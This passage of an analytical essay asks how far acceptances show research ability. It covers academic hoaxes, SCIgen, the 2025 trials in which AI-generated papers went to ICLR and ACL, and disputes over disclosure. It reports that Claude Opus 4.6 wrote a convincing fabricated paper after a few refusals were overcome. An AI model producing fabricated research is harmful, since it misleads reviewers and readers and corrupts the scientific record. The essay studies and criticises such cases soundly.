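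A milestone turns this around. It takes the gatekeeper's reliability for granted and uses the verdict to judge the author, which is safe only if the gatekeeper rarely accepts bad work. The chance that it does so is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, and the top half can't be more than 1, so

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ P(gatekeeper accepts worthless work).

If a journal accepts half the nonsense it receives, an acceptance there can at most double the odds that the author is capable.

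### Sokal's parody

In 1996 *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, published an essay by the physicist Alan Sokal claiming that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal wrote that he wanted to see whether the journal would publish an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' views. The essay likened the axiom of equality in set theory, which merely specifies when two sets are identical, to the feminist idea of equality. Sokal meant any undergraduate studying physics or mathematics to recognise the spoof, but the editors took it for serious scholarship.

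Sokal sent one article to one journal, with nothing to compare it to, and he called the experiment uncontrolled himself. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair*, *Social Text* did not use peer review at the time, so the hoax couldn't have tested referees.

In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal (1997) claimed much less for his hoax than some of his admirers did. He wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the mere fact of publication. In his view, it showed that the editors of one "rather marginal journal" (which he had called "leading" a year earlier) had published an article on quantum physics that they couldn't understand, without consulting anyone who could. It did not show that cultural studies was nonsense or that the field's standards were generally lax. Sokal put more weight on the parody's content, which he had built around real quotations from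 prominent scholars. Those quotations would have been just as open to criticism if the editors had rejected the article.

Another difficulty, which the physicist Steven Weinberg raised in *Sokal's Hoax*, is that a hoaxer's disbelief in an article doesn't show that the article is bad. Suppose an economist working for a union sends a conservative magazine arguments against raising the minimum wage, believing them to be false, and the magazine prints them. The arguments might still be good. Someone has to show separately that the work is bad, which was easy in Sokal's case because the mathematical blunders were elementary.

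The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that Sokal's hoax proved little because it depended on deceiving people who have to trust one another. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel answered him in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They conceded that a referee usually can't verify the data in an experimental paper and has to trust them. But Sokal's essay reported no experiments, they argued, so the editors could have judged its reasoning from the text without knowing whether he was sincere. This seems right, and it means that a hoax with invented data is a much harder test for a referee than one with a bad argument.

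Sokal also maintained that editors should judge ideas "without regard for their provenance", which these editors apparently failed to do. He quotes one of them, Bruce Robbins, admitting later that the article had appealed to them as the work of a "conveniently credentialed ally". A physicist who praised postmodern philosophy was useful to the journal, and it might have rejected the same essay from an unknown graduate student. Sokal didn't test this by submitting an essay under another name. A developer who submits AI work under a respected researcher's name would benefit in the same way, and nobody could tell how much the name contributed to the acceptance.

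### SCIgen

In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were tired of emails inviting them to submit papers to the World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, so they wrote a program to generate a submission. According to the project's page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, the program builds every part of a computer-science paper from a hand-written context-free grammar, which is a set of replacement rules. One rule might replace "sentence" with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another might replace "noun phrase" with one of many technical terms. The program keeps making random replacements until only words are left. The rules make the sentences grammatical but don't deal with meaning. One abstract included the claim that without congestion control "the evaluation of web browsers might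 never have occurred".

The students submitted two papers. The conference rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", as a "non-reviewed paper" (MIT News, *Prank research paper makes the grade*). The organiser, Nagib Callaos, told Reuters that the three reviewers had not responded by the deadline and that he thought it might be unfair to refuse a paper none of them had refused (Frost, 2005, *Scientific Conference Falls for Gibberish Prank*). *MIT Students' Program for Generating Phony Computer-Science Papers Produces a Winner* (Foster, 2005) adds that the unreviewed paper could still compete for best paper of its session. When the students asked for a review of the rejected paper, Callaos replied with statistics from a 1983 study of rejection letters.

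The same program generated both papers and both were meaningless, so the different verdicts can't reflect a difference in merit. An acceptance rate of one in two for meaningless papers would cap the likelihood ratio at about 2, but two submissions are far too few to estimate that rate. The students had also chosen a conference whose standards they already doubted, and they didn't submit to a selective one for comparison.

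### Why SCIgen would have met a milestone

If a forecaster in 2004 had written the milestone "A conference accepts a machine-written paper without detecting that a machine wrote it", SCIgen would have met it the following spring. The paper was a complete manuscript with graphs and references, which satisfies the task, and the conference's acceptance satisfies the quality bar. Even a strict limit on human help would probably have allowed it, because no person wrote any of its sentences. The organisers accepted the paper before they learned that a machine had written it, which satisfies the concealment requirement.

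MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* reports that the students built SCIgen in a week or two between class projects. The program couldn't run an experiment, read a source or notice a contradiction. A forecaster who followed the milestone's wording would have recorded 2005 as the year AI became able to write research papers, seventeen years before ChatGPT was released.

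Obvious changes to the wording don't help much. Requiring acceptance by a journal instead of a conference would have delayed the false alarm by at most four years. In 2009 Philip Davis and a colleague got a SCIgen paper accepted by a journal under the name of the Center for Research in Applied Phrenology, and nobody at the journal seems to have noticed that the initials spell CRAP. Davis withdrew the paper to avoid paying to publish it, according to Science News' *‘CRAP’ paper accepted for publication*.

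Requiring a well-known publisher and peer review would have failed as well. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé found a way to detect SCIgen papers by searching for the program's characteristic vocabulary. In *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature*, he and Dominique Labbé showed that both paid and free databases had indexed such papers. Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014) reports that he had found them in more than thirty conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. Springer had published sixteen of the papers, and the IEEE, the large engineering association, had published more than a hundred. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. The review may have meant little in practice, since one man listed as a conference's programme chair told Labbé that he had never done the job.

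The withdrawals didn't end the problem. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, or about 75 per million computing papers by their estimate. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but the other 197 were still online without any warning. Axios' *Publisher retracts computer-generated research papers* (2021) describes five that IOP Publishing released between 2018 and 2020, and The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* gives a later total of more than 280.

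Most of the people behind these papers never announced a hoax. Cabanac and Labbé found SCIgen papers with bibliographies edited to cite real work, apparently to inflate somebody's citation counts. Labbé had demonstrated this tactic in 2010, when he used SCIgen to write 102 papers by an invented scientist, Ike Antkare, and got them into Google Scholar. Antkare reached an h-index of 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each, and ranked as the 21st most cited scientist in the world. A milestone based on citations instead of acceptance would have been just as easy to meet.

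Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers editors turned away, because Labbé's searches could find only the ones that got through. His counts therefore can't give an acceptance rate. But if a milestone records the first success, one careless conference is enough to meet it, however low the acceptance rate is.

### Bohannon's 304 journals

The science writer John Bohannon did produce an acceptance rate. For a 2013 article in *Science*, he wrote a paper about a supposed cancer drug extracted from lichen and sent versions of it to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper had serious flaws, including a graph that contradicted its conclusion, and he invented the authors and their universities. CJR's *Openly accessible* (2013) describes his test as by far the most ambitious attempt to check peer review in open-access publishing.

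Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) gives the results when *Science* went to press. Of the 304 journals, 157 had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned. The journals that reached a decision accepted it 62% of the time, so an acceptance from a journal picked at random from this group has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6.

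Bohannon also reported that reviewers pointed out the scientific problems in only 36 submissions, and that editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. An outsider who sees only the final decision can't tell whether a reviewer approved the paper, an editor overruled the reviewer or nobody read it.

Bohannon acknowledged that the test was limited by having no control group of subscription journals, so it can't show that open access causes bad reviewing. Labbé pointed out that the SCIgen papers he found had all appeared in subscription products. Bohannon also didn't submit a sound paper, so the test can't show whether these journals preferred good work to bad. Because he drew many of his targets from a list of publishers suspected of taking fees without proper review, the 62% doesn't represent journals in general.

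### The grievance studies papers

Later hoaxers tried to answer the complaint that Sokal had tested only one journal. Starting in 2017, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote twenty papers for journals in gender studies and other fields they called "grievance studies". (This Boghossian, a philosopher at Portland State University, is not the one who defended Sokal.) One paper claimed to draw lessons about rape culture from inspecting the genitals of nearly ten thousand dogs in Portland's parks. Another adapted part of *Mein Kampf* into feminist prose. When the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the project in October 2018, journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them. The three were still trying to publish seven more and had given up on the other six.

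The three argued in an essay in the magazine *Areo* that these fields accept fashionable political conclusions in place of evidence, and that reviewers had often pushed the papers further in that direction. Unlike Sokal's editors, these reviewers were judging work in their own subjects. The hoaxers also noted that seven papers in seven years is often enough to earn tenure.

Critics replied that the project had no comparison group either. The three never sent equally bad papers to journals in fields such as economics or medicine, so they couldn't show that the fields they disliked were worse than others. Some accepted papers relied on invented data, and Paul Boghossian and Nagel had conceded that referees take data on trust. The hoaxers also sent rejected papers to other journals, so their success rate per submission was lower than seven out of twenty.

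The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz later reconstructed the experiment in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020). He found that journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite them, were more likely to reject the papers, and that papers claiming to report empirical data did better. He also observed that the hoaxers followed reviewers' advice so closely that it became harder to tell a hoax from a serious paper. Their early, cruder attempts had failed, but by the end they had learned to write what these journals would accept. The acceptances are evidence that the three had the skill to reproduce a field's style and assumptions, but not that anything in the papers was true.

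In December 2018 Portland State's review board found that Boghossian had done research on human subjects (the editors and reviewers) without its approval. The university later barred him from such research until he completed training. His supporters, who included several famous scientists, saw this as punishment for embarrassing his colleagues. American rules allow a board to approve deception in low-risk research that couldn't otherwise be done, but Boghossian hadn't asked. This weakens the common defence that asking editors for consent would have ruined the test. A university laboratory that secretly sent AI papers to journals to study how reviewers responded could also be asked whether it had approval.

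### Prime numbers and bixonimania

Hoaxers no longer need SCIgen, because large language models can write fake papers for them. In October 2025 Pascual Diago, who teaches mathematics education at the University of Valencia, answered an unsolicited invitation from the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*. He describes the hoax in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*. He used ChatGPT to write a paper reporting, among other things, that working the Fibonacci sequence into labour charts gave pregnant mathematicians "mild cravings for prime numbers". He submitted it under a pseudonym, with references to authors called Sneakydez and Cheatillo.

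The journal's review called the paper "fairly written and interesting" and asked him to cite several unrelated articles. He highlighted some passages in yellow, changed none of them, added the citations and received final acceptance within an hour. The journal billed him $2,949 and published the paper even though he never paid.

Diago also made only one submission to one journal, which he chose because it had behaved badly, and he doubted that anybody needed AI to learn that such journals exist. But his case differs from SCIgen's in a way that bears on milestones, because ChatGPT could have written something sensible and Diago asked it for something absurd. The journal accepted this deliberately bad work, just as other gatekeepers had accepted the output of SCIgen, which could do no better. An acceptance from such a journal therefore wouldn't distinguish a capable system from an incapable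 one.

Thorpe's *AI Hoax Disease Bixonimania Exposes Cracks in European Academic Integrity* retells a *Nature* feature about an invented disease. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up "bixonimania", a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by light from screens. She described it in blog posts and in two preprints, which are posted online without peer review. She stated in the preprints that the whole paper was made up and that the study had recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Within weeks several chatbots were describing the condition as real. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* then cited one of the preprints and called bixonimania an emerging form of a real disorder. *Cureus* retracted that paper in 2026, partly because it cited a fictitious disease.

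No journal accepted Thunström's own papers, so this case can't be counted with Bohannon's acceptances. Here, one article's authors, reviewers and editors all either failed to look up a reference or looked it up without reading it. A single case can't show how often that happens. Even so, a citation in a peer-reviewed journal is weak evidence that anyone has checked the cited work, and a milestone that relied on such a citation would have the same weakness.

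### Good papers refused

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, tested whether journals reject good work, whereas the hoaxes described so far involved journals accepting bad work. They took one article from each of twelve respected journals, all by psychologists at prestigious American departments. They replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, and their reviewers could see authors' names.

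Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which left nine papers to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them. Of the 18 referees, 16 recommended against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws".

Suppose that having passed review once made no difference, and each of the nine had the same 20% chance as any other submission. The probability of at least eight rejections would then be

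0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.44.

So the result is about what we would expect if the journals had drawn nine papers at random from their submissions. If a previously accepted paper had even a 50% chance of being accepted again, the probability of so few acceptances would be only about 0.02. Nine papers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result makes it hard to believe that these journals reliably recognised work they had already approved.

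Peters and Ceci's study doesn't show why the resubmitted articles were rejected. The invented institutions may have hurt them, or the famous ones may have helped them the first time. The findings may also have seemed stale two years later. Resubmitting some articles under their original names, and giving famous names to others from unknown departments, would have helped to separate these explanations. Some of the originals may also have been weak papers accepted by luck. In that case the second referees were right and the first acceptance was the mistake, which is just as much a problem for anyone who wants to use acceptance as a milestone.

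In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a sardonic commentary published with Peters and Ceci's study, the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong (1982) drew on his review of research about journals to compile an "author's formula" for getting published. According to the formula, authors should avoid important problems, surprising results, simple methods and clear writing, and should not challenge existing beliefs or disclose everything they did. If the formula is even partly right, an AI system that made surprising discoveries and explained them plainly would have more trouble with referees than one that produced routine work. Repeated rejections would then be poor evidence that the system lacked ability.

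If developers hid an AI system's role behind an unknown author, its papers would be in much the same position as those from the Tri-Valley Center. Rejections could reflect the author's lack of reputation as much as the quality of the work.

### Selective journals as better filters

The best objection to this evidence is that hoaxers pick easy targets. SCIgen's creators recommend it for conferences suspected of very low standards, Diago answered a spam email, and *Social Text* had no referees. No serious forecaster would tie a milestone to such venues. A paper in *Nature* or the *Annals of Mathematics* has passed review by specialists looking for reasons to reject it.

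For incoherent work, the evidence mostly supports this reply. *PLOS ONE*, a large and reputable open-access journal, was the only journal to raise the ethical problems in Bohannon's paper, and it then rejected the paper for its scientific quality. Lagerspetz's finding about impact factors also supports the reply. The papers in Springer and IEEE proceedings are a reason not to judge a venue by its publisher, but their publication doesn't show that a selective conference would have accepted them. None of these hoaxes measured how often the most selective journals accept nonsense, and the rate is probably very low.

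Peters and Ceci did test selective journals, though only with papers that had already passed review. Their figures suggest that an acceptance is stronger evidence than a rejection. They had one acceptance in nine, or 11%. If that is roughly the chance that such a journal accepts a good paper from an unknown author, and the journal accepts worthless papers 1% of the time, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 11, which is fairly strong evidence of ability. A rejection has a ratio of 0.89 ÷ 0.99, or 0.9, which is almost no evidence against it. If the journal accepts worthless papers 5% of the time instead, the ratio for an acceptance drops to about 2. The argument for selective journals therefore depends on how often they accept worthless papers, which none of these hoaxers measured. Later comparisons of review committees judging the same papers bear on the chance that good work is accepted.

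A selective journal also has little protection against invented results, because its referees normally can't tell from a paper that an experiment never took place. SCIgen couldn't get invented results past them, because anyone reading its papers could quickly see they were nonsense. A language model can, and so could the AI research systems whose papers developers began sending to reviewers in 2025.

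Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia showed how little effort this takes in *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026). After a few refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote him a paper on a machine-learning method that supposedly recovers how proteins fold from gene-activity data, which doesn't contain that information. The paper had professional figures, 35 real references, comparisons with eight real methods and a theorem. Turner thought a reader would need to know both deep learning and single-cell genomics to recognize it as fake.

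Turner didn't submit the paper anywhere, so nobody knows how a selective conference would have treated it. He did ask a fresh session of the same model to review it as a conference submission. The model recommended a strong reject, and found that the biological premise was wrong, the proof invalid and the linked code missing. That is encouraging, since such screening would cost a journal very little. But Turner doesn't report how the model reviewed a sound paper, so his test can't show whether it would have rejected that too.

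## AI-generated papers sent to peer review since 2025

In early 2025 three companies submitted papers written largely or entirely by AI for peer review at workshops of the same conference, ICLR. Sakana AI asked for permission first, while Intology and Autoscience did not tell the conference. Workshops are small specialist meetings attached to the conference. They accept a larger share of submissions than the main programme does, and much of the work is preliminary. Because the trials were so close in venue and date, it is fairly easy to see what difference the protocol makes.

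### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that links several commercial language models to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. It proposes ideas and searches the literature to discard those somebody has already tried. It then writes and runs code, building on its most promising experiments and trying to repair failures. Finally, it plots the results, writes the paper and reviews it. For the workshop, the team gave the system a broad theme and no starting code.

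Before submitting, the team got permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and the research ethics board of the University of British Columbia. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), collects negative results from ideas that sounded promising but failed. The team and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers. They agreed that the team would withdraw them after review, whatever the verdict, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human ones.

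ICBINB's organisers told reviewers in the *Reviewer guidelines* that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. Anyone who preferred not to review such papers could email by 11 February to be reassigned. This opt-out was weaker than asking each reviewer to agree, because a reviewer who only skimmed the guidelines would have taken part without realising it.

The team chose the three papers but did not edit them. It took two of the system's 25 ideas for general machine-learning papers and one of its 136 ideas for applied papers. For the applied paper, the team also selected real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer ideas towards fields such as agriculture and public health. The three ideas led to 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, 24 of them for the paper that later did well. The team discarded attempts whose code failed or didn't test the hypothesis, and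 drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length.

Yamada and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, since the same three papers would have existed without it, along with many worse ones. This is a fair defence of the claim that AI wrote the papers, but it doesn't support any claim about how good the system's papers usually are, because the reviewers saw only three of 37 drafts, chosen by experts.

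The successful paper tested whether a penalty would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, using arithmetic expressions as the test case. It reported that the penalty didn't help. Reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the successful paper, but they never made a final decision because of the planned withdrawal. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could still have rejected it in theory.

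The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions that year, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's researchers reviewed the three papers by the main conference's standards and would have rejected all of them. The team's automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers, also rated all three below those standards.

The successful paper had problems that its reviews didn't catch. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the network could have memorised many of the answers. The paper also described the penalty so unclearly that readers might think it applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the inputs. The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake in their summary. Another reviewer, who gave a 6, chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely failed to understand central parts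 of the paper. Neither review mentions the overlapping data, which would be hard to notice without checking the code.

The trial is good evidence that in early 2025 an AI system could run real experiments and write them up well enough for a workshop, but it is poor evidence of anything more. Jeff Clune, who led the project, called the papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said there that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. The speed and price were more striking. Clune estimated that the paper took up to 15 hours and cost about $140. Yamada and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models, so the trial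 probably understates what later systems can do.

The team calls the trial a version of an "AI Scientist Turing Test", but unlike in Turing's game, the reviewers scored the work. A reviewer who correctly guessed that an AI had written a paper could still give it a 7. This was close to blinding reviewers with their consent, although an opt-out is a weak form of consent. The team also presented the system openly at the same workshop, in a paper titled *The AI Scientist-v2*.

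### Carl and Zochi at ICLR

Autoscience announced in March 2025 that ICLR had accepted papers by its system, Carl. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports that workshops accepted three of its four submissions. *Autoscience Carl* (AI News, 2025) describes what staff contributed. They told Carl at certain stages whether to continue or stop, and they corrected and formatted its citations. For the first paper, they also polished the language and helped write the related work section. They checked the results more thoroughly than a workshop would, by reviewing every line of code, rerunning the experiments and inviting university researchers to verify the work.

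Sakana AI and Autoscience then argued over whose result was better. Sakana AI pointed out that Carl's early papers had gone to a "Tiny Papers" track, which sets a lower bar than most workshops. Reviewers had recommended rejecting Carl's papers on average, but the organisers accepted them anyway. Autoscience replied that Carl had succeeded in three of four attempts, compared with one of three for The AI Scientist, that its papers had gone through the organisers' final decision, and that it had not relied on a workshop for negative results. Both companies' criticisms were valid. In April, Autoscience reported that an ICLR workshop had also accepted a full-length paper by Carl, with human edits only to citations and formatting.

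Intology's system, Zochi, had two papers accepted at ICLR workshops. The forum post *AI-authored papers* reports that one of them scored 7, 6 and 7. These scores are slightly better than those of The AI Scientist's best paper. But people steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures, as Yamada and colleagues note, so the scores can't be credited to the system alone. In its publicity, Intology boasted of "unanimously positive reviews" and quoted a reviewer's praise for a "clever idea".

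The ICLR workshop papers show that in early 2025 AI could do much of the work behind an acceptable short paper. It is harder to say how much, because outsiders could not inspect Carl or Zochi. The AI Scientist's team published its code and reviews, including the unflattering parts, so its more modest result is easier to interpret.

### The dispute over consent

An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither Intology nor Autoscience had told the conference that their papers were AI-generated (*Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity*, 2025). The reviewers believed they were assessing ordinary submissions.

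Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, objected that companies were using peer review to evaluate their products when "no one consented to providing this free labor". He asked companies to tell editors when they do this. Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland said that Sakana AI had asked to run its experiment at a workshop Panda was helping to organise, and that the organisers had refused. Intology and Autoscience gave the organisers of the workshops they submitted to no chance to refuse. Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, suggested that a public agency or regulated company should evaluate AI-generated studies for a fee, using researchers paid for their time.

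Autoscience said legitimate results belong in the public record "regardless of where they originated", according to AI News. It also said people should be able to tell purely AI-generated work from human work. It withdrew Carl's papers from the workshops while organisers worked out their rules, and planned to propose a workshop for automated research at the NeurIPS conference. Its founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility" for automated scientists as it does for human ones, and that the papers contributed to the scientific community.

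The first part of this answer is reasonable, because a sound result is still sound if a machine found it. That is a reason for venues to consider AI work, but not for a company to hide from them that an AI produced it. The second part conflicts with what Autoscience did, since the reviewers had no way to tell Carl's papers from human ones. Withdrawing the papers protected the published record, but the reviewers had already spent time on them.

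*AI-authored papers* quotes Intology's reply that AI should not receive credit as an author and that Intology was discussing with the organisers whether and how to present the results. The reply addresses authorship, but Ammanabrolu and Panda had complained about consent, and a discussion after acceptance comes too late to obtain it.

The disclosure penalty is a real concern, which Sakana AI also raised, and a company could make a stronger defence by arguing that it must hide AI's role to get a fair hearing. But the penalty doesn't justify hiding that role from both reviewers and organisers, because Sakana AI's trial shows that a company can keep the labels from reviewers while telling the organisers everything.

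TechCrunch cites a survey in which 40% of academics said they spend two to four hours reviewing a study. At that rate, with three reviewers per paper, The AI Scientist's papers would have taken 18 to 36 hours of volunteer labour to review, and Carl's first four submissions would have taken 24 to 48. A conference can absorb that. But a paper that costs $140 to generate takes six to twelve hours of unpaid expert time to review, so a company that submits many papers shifts most of the burden onto other people.

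### Zochi at ACL 2025

Intology then announced in *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* (2025) that the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings. The paper, "Tempest", extended one of the workshop papers and was about getting chatbots to break their safety rules. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions that year and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%. Intology said that the senior reviewer who weighed the other reviews gave the paper a final score of 4, which placed it in the top 8.2%.

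Intology called Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of this rank. By Intology's account, people supplied the general research area, and Zochi chose the direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People then made the figures, corrected minor errors and checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers without Zochi's help. A reviewer who has misunderstood a paper or wants another comparison may raise the score after a good reply. "Independently" is therefore too strong, although by Intology's account the system did most of the research.

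The paper's authors were people at Intology, which recommends mentioning an AI system in the acknowledgements rather than listing it as an author. The company announced Zochi's role in the accepted paper in late May 2025 (on the 26th, according to Reed) in *Zochi's Historic Breakthrough*. In that announcement, it didn't claim to have told ACL or the reviewers about Zochi before they made their decision. Intology had publicly credited Zochi with the earlier workshop version in March, so an ACL reviewer who recognised the project could have found out about Zochi's involvement. But reviewers of anonymous papers are not supposed to look for the authors, so publicity about an earlier version is a poor substitute for telling the programme chairs.

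Intology defended its approach by saying that "intellectual contributions should be judged by their substance rather than their source". This is hard to fault as a rule for reviewers, and Sokal said much the same about editors. But the company's announcement was entirely about the source, which it wanted everyone except the reviewers to pay attention to.

This acceptance is the strongest evidence of ability among the 2025 trials, because a paper is much less likely to get into ACL's main proceedings by luck than into a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Intology submitted only one paper, so the burden on reviewers was small and there were no rejected submissions. However, Intology chose that paper because it thought it valuable enough to publish, and didn't report how many others Zochi had written. The result supports the claim that AI could produce research at the level of a top conference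 in 2025 with experts selecting and checking its work and answering its critics. It is unknown whether Zochi could have done so alone.

### Project Rachel

In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) tested whether an AI could acquire a scholarly reputation. In March 2025 they began publishing papers under the name Rachel So, an invented scholar whose work was entirely AI-generated. The project was a small-scale version of Kitano's idea of giving an AI the persona of a scientist for the Nobel challenge. By October, Rachel So had published more than ten papers, mostly on AI and academic publishing. The researchers avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where mistakes could do more harm.

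Journals and preprint servers do not allow AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar indexed them. Each paper included the statement "Rachel So is an AI scientist", but So's Google Scholar profile did not. Somebody who saw only the profile or a citation would probably assume that So was a person.

On 16 August 2025 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a submission, apparently without realising that So was an AI. The researchers declined but did not tell the editor why, to avoid disturbing the experiment. Ten days later a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden became the first known work to cite So. The researchers think the student probably didn't know that So was an AI either.

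They had considered an openly artificial name, such as "Rachel AI-Generated", but rejected it because they believed "AI stigma" would get in the way of measuring So's impact. They picked an anagram of "e-scholar" instead, which they describe as a subtle indication of So's nature, though few readers are likely to solve it. In effect, they expected the disclosure penalty to apply to So's whole career. If they are right, part of the recognition So received depended on people not noticing the disclosure. A second identity with the artificial name and papers of similar quality would have helped to show how large that part was.

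The project provides little evidence about AI's research ability, because no referee judged any of So's papers, but it does show how loosely some editors check the people they recruit. They could have learned the truth by opening one paper, much as readers of the bixonimania preprints could have. The researchers also report that Perplexity, an AI search engine, ranked one of So's papers as its top source on journal policies for AI-generated content, and they treat this as recognition of the paper's value. A high ranking is weak evidence of quality, as the invented Ike Antkare's citation record showed.

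The project did little direct harm. It wasted an invitation and misled at least one reader. It also left an editor uninformed after the invitation had served its purpose. Monperrus and colleagues admit to a tension between disclosing something in a document and making sure people see it. They reply that So's few papers are negligible beside the citation rings and fraudulent journals that already distort the record. That is true of the papers, but it doesn't explain why they could not tell the editor.

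### Later submissions and new rules

Undisclosed AI text had become a routine problem by the time ICLR prepared its 2026 conference. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the conference received nearly 20,000 submissions and that the detection company Pangram scanned them. Very few papers appeared to be entirely AI-written, but AI had produced more than half the text in 9%. These figures don't count automated research projects like Zochi's, because a text detector can't show whether a person or an AI had the idea or ran the experiments.

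For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, though he conceded that venues usually lack reliable ways to detect them. ICML (2026) counts submitting low-quality AI-generated content as scientific misconduct. A company that repeated Autoscience's approach at ICLR would now break an explicit rule, and even Sakana AI's approach would need an exemption at the main conference. ICBINB's 2026 *Reviewer guidelines* contains no notice about AI-generated papers, so the workshop apparently did not repeat its experiment.

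Nobody has shown that the 2025 trials caused these rules, and the growth in submissions is probably the larger reason. AAAI, another major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). AAAI responded partly by adding an AI-written review to the human ones and letting authors and reviewers see which was the AI's. But undisclosed trials make an overloaded system harder to run, because organisers who can't rely on authors' word have to spend time policing submissions.

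Some developers have found other ways to show what their systems can do. In October 2025, researchers held a conference for openly AI-authored papers. Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2025) covered it, and one expert quoted there welcomed the chance to assess AI reviewing systems too. R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* reports that Autoscience's system won a silver medal against 3,300 teams in Santa 2025, a contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle. The contest tests a much narrower skill than writing a paper, but its scores don't depend on who the judges think did the work, and Autoscience could enter without taking up peer reviewers' time.

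### The trials compared

| Trial | Who knew beforehand | Papers submitted | Human contribution | What happened afterwards | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, ICLR workshop | ICLR, organisers and ethics board; reviewers knew that 3 of 43 papers were AI-generated | 3, of which 1 scored above the acceptance threshold | Chose ideas, experiments and drafts; edited nothing | Team withdrew all three, as agreed in advance | First fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review |
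| Carl, first ICLR papers | Autoscience did not inform ICLR | 4, of which workshops accepted 3 | Stop-or-go decisions, citations, some writing | Autoscience withdrew the papers | First AI system to produce peer-reviewed research |
| Zochi, ICLR workshops | Intology did not inform ICLR | 2 accepted | Steered experiments, made figures | Intology discussed presentation with organisers | "Unanimously positive reviews" |
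| Zochi, ACL 2025 | Intology reported no advance notice to ACL | 1, which ACL accepted | Figures, corrections, checking, replies to reviewers | Intology announced Zochi's role after acceptance | First AI system to pass review "independently" at a top conference |
| Project Rachel | Papers carried a disclosure; the profile did not | None sent to peer review | Designed the identity, chose the field, built the software | Researchers declined the review invitation without telling the editor why | An AI identity can gain scholarly recognition |

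## What one undetected acceptance proves, and how anyone would know of it

Intology submitted one paper by Zochi to ACL, which accepted it. How much that shows about Zochi depends on how often such a conference accepts papers that deserve it and how often it accepts papers that don't. We can't estimate either rate for a selective conference from the hoaxes. The best figures come from NeurIPS, where the organisers have twice had two committees judge the same papers.

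### Two committees for the same papers

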